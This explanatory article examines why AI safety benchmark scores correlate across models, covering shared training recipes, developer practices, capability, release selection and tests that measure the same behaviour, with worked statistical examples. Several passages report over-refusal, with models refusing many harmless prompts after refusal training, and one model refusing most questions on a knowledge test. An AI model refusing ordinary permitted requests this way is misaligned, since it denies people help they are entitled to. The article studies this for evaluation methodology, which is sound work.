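# Shared training recipes and developer practices as confounders of correlations between AI safety scores

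## Why safety scores can rise together across models

Evaluators test language models for many safety properties, such as refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully, and ignoring instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. A model's result on one such test is a safety score, and higher means safer. Models that score well on one safety test often score well on another. Two scores can rise together without either property affecting the other, because many models share training data and methods, and some developers apply many safety measures together. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that progress on one property helps the other.

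In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine areas. Scores for avoiding hallucination (making up facts) and scores for writing secure code had a correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This does not support the conclusion that a developer who reduces hallucination will also get more secure code, because the correlation comes from comparing finished models with one another. The researchers did not take a single model, reduce its hallucinations and then test its code again.

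Deniz and colleagues attribute the 0.73 correlation to better core capabilities, which would lift both scores. But they, too, sometimes infer changes within a model from differences between models. Models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of -0.39 between jailbreak resistance and readiness to answer harmless prompts. They concluded that models become less willing to answer harmless prompts as their jailbreak resistance improves. The correlation alone cannot establish this, though it may well be true. The strict models they name (Claude 4.5 and GPT-120B) come from different companies, with different practices, than the permissive ones (Gemini 3, Grok 4 and a Llama 4 model).

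Safety scores do not always rise together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability consistently ranked models similarly, while tests of the same safety concept did not. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety tests and found that many pairs had very low correlations and only the three jailbreak tests clearly moved together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between two tests of refusing harmful requests across 134 models, but truthfulness was nearly independent of how strictly a model refuses. The strong correlations are mostly between tests of refusal, where shared refusal training should affect scores but where two tests are also most likely to be measuring the same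 thing.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while an assistant answers Paris. Post-training, which includes all training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant. Its data, objectives and order of stages make up the recipe.

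Most recipes begin with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is a request, y is a good answer to it, y_t is the answer's t-th token (a word or part of a word), and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token after the request and the earlier tokens. Developers usually add refusal data to D, the set of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this as adding harmful requests whose "good answer" is a refusal, and the same formula covers these and the ordinary examples. Citing earlier experiments, the paper reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for a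 model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

Preference training usually follows, using judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict those judgments, then trains the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

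*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open example. The Allen Institute for AI trained one base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the institute released the data for each stage. Developers of most other open models release the finished weights but not the data. Their recipes also differ a good deal. According to Lambert, several recent developers train a group of specialist models and then train one final model to imitate them all, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, while others do not. Two "chat models" in the same table may therefore share nearly all of their post-training or rather little of it.

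### Correlation and common causes

A correlation coefficient measures how far two quantities change together. For models with scores x and y on two tests, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{s_x\,s_y}$$

The covariance, cov(x, y), is the average over all models of the product of each model's differences from the mean on the two tests. Dividing it by the standard deviations s_x and s_y, which measure the spread of scores on each test, removes the units and gives Pearson's coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1. This coefficient measures only straight-line relations, and one or two unusual models can shift it badly. Many safety studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with the model's rank on that test and correlates the ranks. If no models tie, it equals 1 - 6Σd²/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between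 a model's two ranks. The choice matters when the relation is curved. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics article, gives an example in which one quantity always rises with the other, so Spearman's coefficient would be 1, but Pearson's is only 0.78.

Neither coefficient shows why two quantities move together. A confounder is a common cause of both that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry one have more strokes because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes strokes, so taking the lighters away would not prevent any strokes.

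### Three rival explanations

Capability is the most familiar common cause of two safety scores. A pupil who reads well tends to get good marks in both history and geography, but memorizing the dates of battles won't raise the geography mark. Similarly, a model that follows long instructions accurately and knows more facts may do better on tests of both truthfulness and secure coding. Deniz and colleagues found that the average over their nine areas rose from 59.0 to 73.4 between the 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family whose models they say share the same post-training. A panel that mixes small and large models will show some correlation for this reason alone.

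A shared training recipe could also make safety scores rise together. One vaccine protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, so people who are immune to measles tend to be immune to mumps too, even though immunity to one doesn't protect against the other. Post-training can similarly raise several safety scores at once. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its released stages and measured how often its final answers gave harmful help on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another language model judged the answers.

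| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The two rankings of these five versions differ only in the order of two adjacent versions, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. All five have the same size and pretraining, so the differences in both scores come from post-training. Most of the change occurred during instruction tuning, and the later stages of the Instruct branch reversed a little of the gain on both tests. However, both tests use requests for harmful help, so some agreement was expected. Each stage also changed the data and the objective together, so the table does not isolate the effect of either.

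Refusal data alone can have this kind of effect, as *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training on hard harmful prompts made the models safer but also left them refusing between 32% and 55% of plain harmless prompts (over-refusal). When the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, over-refusal fell to between 14% and 19%, and attacks on three safety benchmarks still succeeded far less often than before training. So the trade-off between strictness and helpfulness seen across released models depends partly on what their developers put into the refusal data.

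The remaining explanation is that a developer that takes one safety measure may also take others. Medical researchers call this pattern healthy-user bias. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* explains that people who take statins to prevent heart disease also tend to eat better, exercise more and attend cancer screening, and that they have lower rates of illnesses that statins don't affect. Similarly, a developer that pays for a large set of refusal data may also filter its pretraining text, hire people to attack its models before release and train them to resist planted instructions. Some safety measures are not part of the training recipe. Deniz and colleagues tested commercial models as customers use them, with the providers' content filters switched on, so a score in their table can reflect a filter as well as a model.

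Differences between developers can make two safety scores correlate across models even when the scores don't correlate among any one developer's models. Suppose a careful developer has three models that score 90, 92 and 94 on refusing harmful requests and 81, 84 and 81 on resisting planted instructions. A careless developer has three that score 60, 62 and 64 on the first test and 51, 54 and 51 on the second. The within-developer correlation is exactly zero for both developers, but the pooled correlation, calculated across all six models, is 0.99. Most published tables report only the pooled correlation.

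Real panels have at least some of this clustering. In the *aiXamine* leaderboard, four Qwen3.5 models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters all score between 98 and 100 on jailbreak resistance, between 85 and 87 on safety alignment and between 48 and 55 on privacy. For many purposes, they are closer to one observation than to four. We cannot tell from the scores whether the similarity comes from Alibaba's training recipe or from something else Alibaba does.

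The three explanations can all be true at once, and none of them rules out that one safety property helps another. But because of them, the correlation would look much the same even without such an effect.

### The objection to *Safetywashing*

Much of this argument appeared in a 2024 exchange on the forum LessWrong. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had found that about half of safety benchmarks closely follow general capability, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented that work on the forum. A commenter, shash42, doubted that the correlations revealed much about the benchmarks. The commenter argued that more capable models came out later, when their developers presumably had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety would rise together. The correlation would then reflect how AI development had gone so far.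 If developers began removing weapons-related knowledge from new models, tests of that risk would start to correlate positively with capability too. The commenter added that the choice of models could also change the result, and that someone could deliberately lower a correlation by adding models that had received a lot of safety work.

The exchange was about safety and capability, but the same point applies to a pair of safety scores. If later models have had more safety work of every kind, release date alone will make the two scores correlate.

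The post's co-author adamk accepted most of this, replying that correlations are not evidence of a causal or intrinsic link and that they depend on both the capability tests and the set of models. The post had not claimed that a correlation found in one set of models would hold in more capable models or in those with new safety techniques. In adamk's view, correlations were a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

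Later work supports the warning about the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on recognising harmless behaviour in records of AI agents at work with their scores on refusing harmful tasks. The rank correlation was -0.64 across seven models, which they admit they first interpreted as a trade-off. Across 18 models it was +0.02, but leaving out one developer could shift it to anywhere from -0.22 to +0.39, depending on which developer. A quarter of the random samples of seven models they drew from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

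In the reply, adamk discussed the "model class", an idea that an earlier draft of the paper had stressed more. A model class is the set of models made with the same mix of techniques, such as RLHF or training against attacks. RLHF, for example, might link truthfulness to capability in a way that other training does not. In adamk's view, the correlations make most sense within one class, or even one family of models. The authors were able to compare base and chat models, and found smaller and less consistent differences than they had expected. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correlation with capability was 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the correlations were almost identical.

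That result is evidence against the idea that post-training creates all the correlations, but it is only weak evidence about recipes. The "chat model" class includes models from developers who used a great deal of refusal data and from developers who used hardly any. The comparison also measured how each safety score correlates with capability, not how safety scores correlate with each other. A narrower class would make a better test, but it would leave fewer models and require knowing recipes that most developers do not publish.

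Someone with a table of models and safety scores therefore has to decide which effect to study, check whether the two tests measure the same behaviour, and record what the models and their developers share. Experiments that change one training ingredient on a fixed base model, or change model size under a fixed recipe, can then show how much each contributes. The next step is to adjust the released models' scores for capability and see what differences between developers remain.

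## Deciding which effect to estimate

Instruction tuning made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 much safer on both sets of harmful requests that Latif and colleagues used. We can tell from their figures how the tuning changed each score, but not whether getting better at refusing one set made the model better at refusing the other, because the tuning acted on both at once.

An analyst has to choose the question before computing anything, because the choice determines how to handle the training recipe. If we ask what a recipe does, it is the treatment, meaning the thing whose effect we want to measure, and adjusting for it would remove that effect. The same recipe is a confounder if we ask whether a gain in property A causes a gain in property B. We then have to adjust for it, or we will attribute to A changes in B that the training caused.

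*What Is Your Estimand?*, a sociology article, argues that every quantitative study should state its target quantity, the estimand, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. "The average change in an AI model's refusal score if its developer had left out the refusal data" meets this standard. "The coefficient on truthfulness in a regression of refusal scores" does not, because its value depends on which other variables are in the regression.

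König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of changing a recipe in this way:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[\,y(a)\mid\psi\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,y(\varnothing)\mid\psi\,]$$

Here ψ is the original recipe, a is a change to it, y(a) is the score after the change and y(∅) is the score without it. The averages are over the random variation between training runs. König and colleagues count everything in training as the recipe, including pretraining, but the definition also works for post-training alone. The formula includes ψ because the same change may affect one model's score more than another's.

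The effect of one property on another is harder to define. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) try to define it for capabilities in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. In their diagrams, an arrow from A to B means that an intervention aimed at A can also change B through the model's internal workings. They treat fine-tuning as the intervention and the base model as a common cause of all the capabilities. Using leaderboard scores for models fine-tuned from four base models, they infer a chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics. The inference relies on the assumption that each independent source of variation acts directly on only one capability, or nearly so.

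That assumption is doubtful for safety training. The same refusal examples can change how a model treats both harmful and harmless requests, so B may change because the examples affected it directly. To show that A affects B, an experimenter would need a way to change A without also training B. Developers can change only the training or the system around the model, not truthfulness by itself, so the effect of the recipe is more useful to estimate for most of their decisions.

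Some people need neither effect because they only want to predict one score from another. For example, a company may know an unfamiliar model's refusal score and want to guess its score on planted instructions. The pooled correlation is useful for that, as long as the new model comes from the same sort of population as the panel.

### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The main causes of two safety properties, A and B, are capability (C), the recipe (R) and the developer's other practices (D), such as content filters.

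| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C → A and C → B | More capable models do better on both tests |
| R → A and R → B | The same post-training changes both properties |
| D → A and D → B | Filters and other measures outside post-training affect both |
| D → R and D → C | Well-funded, careful developers may build both better recipes and stronger models |
| R → C | Post-training can itself raise or lower capability |
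| A → B | The disputed effect of one property on the other |
| A → release and B → release | Developers look at both properties before releasing a model |

To estimate the effect of A on B, we have to block every path that leads from A back to a common cause and then forward to B, such as A ← R → B. Comparing only models with the same recipe R blocks that path but leaves the paths through C and D open.

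If the recipe is the treatment, D becomes the main confounder, because a careful developer may both choose a better recipe and add a filter. We shouldn't adjust for A in that case, because any improvement the recipe makes to B by improving A is part of the recipe's effect. Likewise, the total effect of a developer's practices includes the part that comes through the choice of recipe.

### Where the covariance of two scores comes from

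Suppose that each score is a weighted sum of the three causes plus noise:

$$x=a_xC+b_xR+d_xD+e_x$$

$$y=a_yC+b_yR+d_yD+e_y$$

The weights show how strongly each cause affects each score. For simplicity, R is a single number, which could stand for the amount of refusal data, for instance. A fuller model would have a separate term for each ingredient.

To find the covariance of x and y, we pair each of the four terms in x with each of the four in y, which gives sixteen covariances. We assume that the noise is unrelated to C, R and D, so the six pairs that combine noise with one of them are zero. The rest add up to

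$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{cov}(x,y)={}&a_xa_y\operatorname{var}(C)+b_xb_y\operatorname{var}(R)+d_xd_y\operatorname{var}(D)\\&+(a_xb_y+b_xa_y)\operatorname{cov}(C,R)\\&+(a_xd_y+d_xa_y)\operatorname{cov}(C,D)\\&+(b_xd_y+d_xb_y)\operatorname{cov}(R,D)\\&+\operatorname{cov}(e_x,e_y)\end{aligned}$$

The top line shows what each cause contributes by affecting both scores. The next three lines are cross terms, which appear because the causes are correlated with each other, and they can be large. Suppose every weight is 1, C, R and D each have variance 1, and each score has independent noise with variance 2. If the causes are uncorrelated, the scores have covariance 3, each score has variance 5, and the correlation is 0.60. If each pair of causes has covariance 0.5, the cross terms add 3 to the scores' covariance, raising it to 6, and raise each score's variance to 8, so the correlation is 0.75.

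Cross terms can also link two scores that share no direct cause. Suppose a secure-coding score depends only on capability and a refusal score only on the recipe. Every term in the top line is then zero, but the covariance still equals cov(C, R). If developers with stronger models also have better refusal data, the two scores will rise together because the developer influences both capability and the recipe.

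The sign of the cross terms isn't obvious. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in estimates of how fast training methods improve. Dataset size and method quality could be positively correlated, because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, or negatively correlated, because a company with better methods may need less data to lead the market. In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unmeasured quality was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was -0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much the unmeasured quality varies.

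The same could happen with safety scores. An analyst who adjusts for capability but has no measure of developer practices will attribute to capability some of the effect of those practices, or of their absence.

Two tests of one model may also share some of their noise. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated pretraining and post-training with the same data but different random seeds, which determine, for example, the order of the examples. The resulting models differed in how often they refused jailbreaks and in which ones they refused. A model that by chance refuses less often may score low on two refusal tests at once, and adjusting for capability, recipe or developer would not remove that correlation.

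So far x has had no effect on y. If it does have one, we add a term gx to the equation for y, where g is the number of points that y gains for each point gained by x. Writing K for the whole covariance above, we get

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\operatorname{var}(x)}=g+\frac{K}{\operatorname{var}(x)}$$

The left-hand side is the slope from a simple regression of y on x. In the example with correlated causes, K is 6 and the variance of x is 8, so the slope is 0.75 even when g is zero. An analyst could conclude that raising x by 10 points raises y by 7.5 points, when x has no effect on y.

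### Nine models from three developers

Pooled and within-developer correlations can have opposite signs. In this invented example, three developers have three models each, and each pair gives one model's scores (x, y).

| Developer | First model | Second model | Third model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (36, 49) | (40, 45) | (44, 41) | (40, 45) |
| Central | (56, 64) | (60, 60) | (64, 56) | (60, 60) |
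| South | (76, 79) | (80, 75) | (84, 71) | (80, 75) |

Within each developer, y falls by 4 points whenever x rises by 4, so every within-developer correlation is -1. The pooled correlation is +0.90.

To see why, we can split the sum of products, which is the covariance before dividing by the number of models. Let j label the developer and i the model, and let n_j be the number of models from developer j:

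$$\sum_{j,i}(x_{ij}-\bar x)(y_{ij}-\bar y)=\sum_j n_j(\bar x_j-\bar x)(\bar y_j-\bar y)+\sum_{j,i}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(y_{ij}-\bar y_j)$$

The split is exact, because the differences from a developer's own mean always add up to zero. Both overall means are 60. North's mean is 20 points below the overall mean on x and 15 below on y, South's is 20 and 15 above, and Central's is exactly average. The between-developer part is therefore

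$$3\,[(-20)(-15)+(0)(0)+(20)(15)]=1800$$

Within each developer, the products are (-4)(4), 0 and (4)(-4), which sum to -32. The sum across the three developers is -96, so the total is 1800 - 96 = 1704.

The same split gives the sums of squares. For x, these are 2400 between developers and 96 within them, or 2496 in all. For y, they are 1350 and 96, or 1446. The pooled correlation is then

$$r=\frac{1704}{\sqrt{2496\times1446}}\approx0.90$$

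Scores differ so much more between developers than within them that the perfect negative relation inside every developer barely lowers the pooled figure. The pooled regression slope is 1704/2496, or about 0.68. A developer relying on it would expect a 10-point gain in x to raise y by nearly 7 points, but the trend among its own models suggests that y would fall by 10.

Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a sociology article from 1950, gave the exact relation between correlations across groups, within groups and in the whole population. Rearranged, it is

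$$r=\eta_x\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where η² is the share of a score's variation that lies between groups. In our example, the shares are 96% for x and 93% for y, and the correlation between the developers' means is +1. The two parts come to about 0.95 and -0.05. Bliese, in *waba {multilevel}*, documents a function in the statistical language R that does this calculation for any table with a column for groups.

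In the 1930 United States census, Robinson found that foreign-born people were somewhat more likely than others to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But across the nine divisions of the country, the share of foreign-born people and the share of illiterate people had a correlation of -0.619. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled where literacy was high. The correlation also depended on the size of the groups, and was -0.526 across states. An analyst can likewise get different answers by grouping language models by family, developer or country.

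The within-developer correlation doesn't necessarily measure a causal effect either. In our example, a real conflict between the two properties could produce it, but so could a habit of giving larger models less refusal data. Comparing models within a developer removes only the influence of factors that all its models share, so factors that vary from one model to the next can still confound the correlation.

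### When each developer has one recipe

Suppose North, Central and South each use a single recipe for all their models. We can write the score of model i from developer j as

$$x_{ij}=m+r_j+d_j+e_{ij}$$

where m is the overall mean, r is the recipe's effect and d is the effect of the developer's other practices. Only the sum of r and d ever appears in the data. The mean scores on x were 40, 60 and 80, which would fit recipe effects of -20, 0 and +20 with no developer effects at all. They would fit the reverse equally well. They would also fit recipe effects of -30, 0 and +30 with developer effects of +10, 0 and -10, in which case the lowest-scoring developer has the best practices apart from its recipe.

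Regression cannot distinguish between these accounts because recipe and developer are collinear, which means that their separate effects are not identified. Ordinary regression software drops one of the variables or reports an error. A method such as ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, returns two numbers, but how it divides the gap between recipe and developer depends on the penalty. König and colleagues describe the missing condition as conditional positivity. To adjust for the developer, we need some chance of seeing every recipe of interest within each developer.

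Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help separate the effects of recipe and developer if the two always vary together. This would be true even of a panel as large as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full panel of 192 models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each family of models its own terms to capture differences in architecture and training. This is reasonable for predicting benchmark scores, the paper's main purpose, but the terms combine everything that distinguishes one family from another.

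An analyst can separate the effects of recipe and developer practices when the two are imperfectly correlated, but the estimates are imprecise if the correlation is strong. If measures of the two have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated recipe effect is 1/(1 - 0.95²), or about ten, times what it would be with no correlation. The analyst would need roughly ten times as many models for the same precision.

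One well-chosen case of a developer using another's recipe can be more informative than many extra models. Suppose North also trains some models with Central's recipe, and they average 55 on x. Changing the recipe raised North's mean from 40 to 55, so the recipe accounts for 15 of the 20 points between North and Central. Central's other practices, or its base models, account for the remaining 5. This holds only if changing the recipe has the same effect on both developers' models.

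The table shows what an analyst can learn from different kinds of variation.

| What varies | What it isolates | What may still be mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Several recipes on the same base model | The recipe effect for that base model | Other practices, if different developers did the post-training |
| The same recipe on several base models | The effect of the base model, including its capability | Size and pretraining data, if both change |
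| Several recipes inside one developer | The recipe effect under that developer's usual practices | A new base model introduced along with the new recipe |
| One developer over time | The combined effect of everything the developer changed | Capability, recipe and other practices, which often change together |

The strongest design crosses several recipes with several base models, as some experimenters have done, because it can show whether the recipe effect depends on the base. Results from capability tests suggest that it sometimes will. Jin and colleagues compared the score patterns of models fine-tuned from the eight most common base models on a public leaderboard. Five of the eight had almost the same pattern, while the other three were clearly different. Safety scores may vary more or less than capability scores from one base to another.

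### Models that developers never release

A panel of released models leaves out the candidates that developers rejected. If developers look at both safety scores before deciding which candidates to release, their decisions can change the correlation between those scores in the panel.

Suppose a developer trains nine candidates, one for each combination of scores of 50, 60 and 70 on two tests. The two scores are unrelated. An outside analyst sees only the models that the developer releases:

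| Release rule | Models released | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 9 | 0 |
| The two scores add up to at least 120 | 6 | -0.5 |
| The two scores are no more than 10 points apart | 7 | +0.5 |
| Both conditions | 4 | 0 |

Both rules create an apparent relation between the two properties that does not exist among the candidates. Under the rule about the total, a model with a low score on one test needs a high score on the other, so the properties appear to trade off. The rule against uneven scores makes them appear to support each other.

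Selection can also hide a real relation. If the developer had trained only the seven candidates with similar scores, the correlation between the two scores would be +0.5. Releasing only those whose scores total at least 120 would leave four models and a correlation of zero.

Release is a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two variables. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with two coins and a bell that rings if at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if we hear the bell and see that one coin is tails, we know the other is heads. Looking only at cases where the bell rang creates a negative correlation between the coins.

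They also found this distortion in a British study of families. In the full group, a genetic risk score for smoking was not associated with whether the mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no association). In a smaller sub-study with fewer smokers and more educated mothers, the odds ratio was 1.20. In their simulations, however, the bias was small in absolute terms, and it was easy to detect mainly because the samples had about 500,000 people. The genes in those simulations affected participation only indirectly. The distortion could be considerably larger for AI models, because a developer may decide whether to release a model using the same tests that an analyst later correlates, or similar ones.

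König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies privately test many variants of a language model and publish only the best score. This shows that the public models and scores aren't a random sample of what developers have produced. However, the evidence concerns competition on a leaderboard and doesn't show how developers weigh safety scores before a release.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also bias an estimate. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for researchers in physics education, gives an example in which the true effect of one variable on another is 0.20, but a regression that also controls for a collider estimates it as -0.19. In a safety table, an overall rating that averages the two scores would be a collider because both scores affect it, so analysts should not control for it when studying how the scores are related.

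If developers published their rejected candidates, we could check the effect of selection directly. Otherwise we can only test how much it might matter. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* recommends trying several plausible ways people could have entered a sample, and working out how large an association each would create if there were no causal effect. The result is reliable only if the assumed size and direction of the selection are right, so one scenario isn't enough. For a panel of models with a correlation of +0.6, an analyst could simulate candidates with unrelated scores and apply a range of rules for which ones are released. If only an implausible rule produces a correlation that high, selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

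## Checking whether two scores measure the same behaviour

The causal diagram treats A and B as different properties, but two tests that both reward refusing harmful requests may measure the same one. Any recipe that makes a model refuse more will raise both scores, and so will an instruction to refuse everything. An analyst should check for this overlap before adjusting for capability or developer, because those adjustments can't make the tests measure different properties.

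Two tests of the same behaviour won't agree perfectly, because chance affects each score. Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of a score's variance that isn't noise. If two tests measure exactly the same thing and their noise is unrelated, their correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the two reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 would therefore have a correlation of 0.9. When two refusal tests correlate that strongly, it is roughly what we should expect from measuring one behaviour twice.

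### Eight safety tests and three factors

A raw pass rate treats every question alike, although some questions catch out nearly every model and others almost none. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to eight safety tests, with models as the test-takers and safe responses as the correct answers. They used the two-parameter version:

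$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that model m passes item j. The model's ability is θ_m and the item's difficulty is b_j. The item's discrimination, a_j, determines how sharply the item separates models with ability above its difficulty from those below. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher passes 73% of the time when the discrimination is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the response the test rewards, so on a refusal test it means a tendency to refuse.

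The researchers estimated each model's ability on each test separately. They compared the tests using only the 134 models that had a valid grade on every item. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables (factors) that could reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A single "safety" factor fitted the correlations badly. They chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

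| Test | Intended to measure | Grading method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
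| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Text matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two refusal tests that correlated at 0.89, had correlations between -0.67 and -0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single hidden variable, readiness to refuse, could explain most of the pattern in all three tests. "Strictness" is a better name for this variable than "safety", because a model can be too ready to refuse.

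Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness. The 0.01 is the correlation between two factors, and individual tests can be more strongly correlated. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA, for example, had a correlation of -0.56.

The factors don't quite match the tests' stated purposes. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are both meant to test refusal, but neither was grouped with the other refusal tests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests graded by text matching, so the contextual harm factor may partly reflect the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of which tests go together, not as validated concepts. They also say they cannot tell from their data whether there are two dimensions or three.

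Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it can't distinguish between their possible causes. Refusal strictness could be a single disposition, or several habits that the same developers tend to train together. The correlation of 0.01 also doesn't show that refusal training has no effect on truthfulness, because a harmful effect could cancel out a positive link through capability. The analysis also treated the models as independent, although 36 of the models in the full set came from Alibaba, many of them closely related.

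### Why a shared label is not enough

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests that the easier method, grouping tests by what their makers say they measure, is unreliable for safety. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and assigned each benchmark to a concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the middling ones, and four on which the answer format distorted the rankings. Among the other 48, the average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

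Some of these tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 on average. A correlation between BBQ accuracy and secure coding may therefore reflect little more than capability.

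Refusals can also affect scores on tests that aren't meant to measure refusal. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a low score counts as safe. The researchers marked refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score largely measured refusal rather than dangerous knowledge.

Even a single test can mix several behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Half of the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter put the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid some of the answers and predicted them. When they gave each model a separate ability for each kind of item, the average prediction error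 (log-loss) was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best version with a single ability per model.

Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, not on whether it recognises harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only 296 HarmBench items, about the number that would remain without the copyright ones. That may help explain why their HarmBench results agreed so closely with another refusal test.

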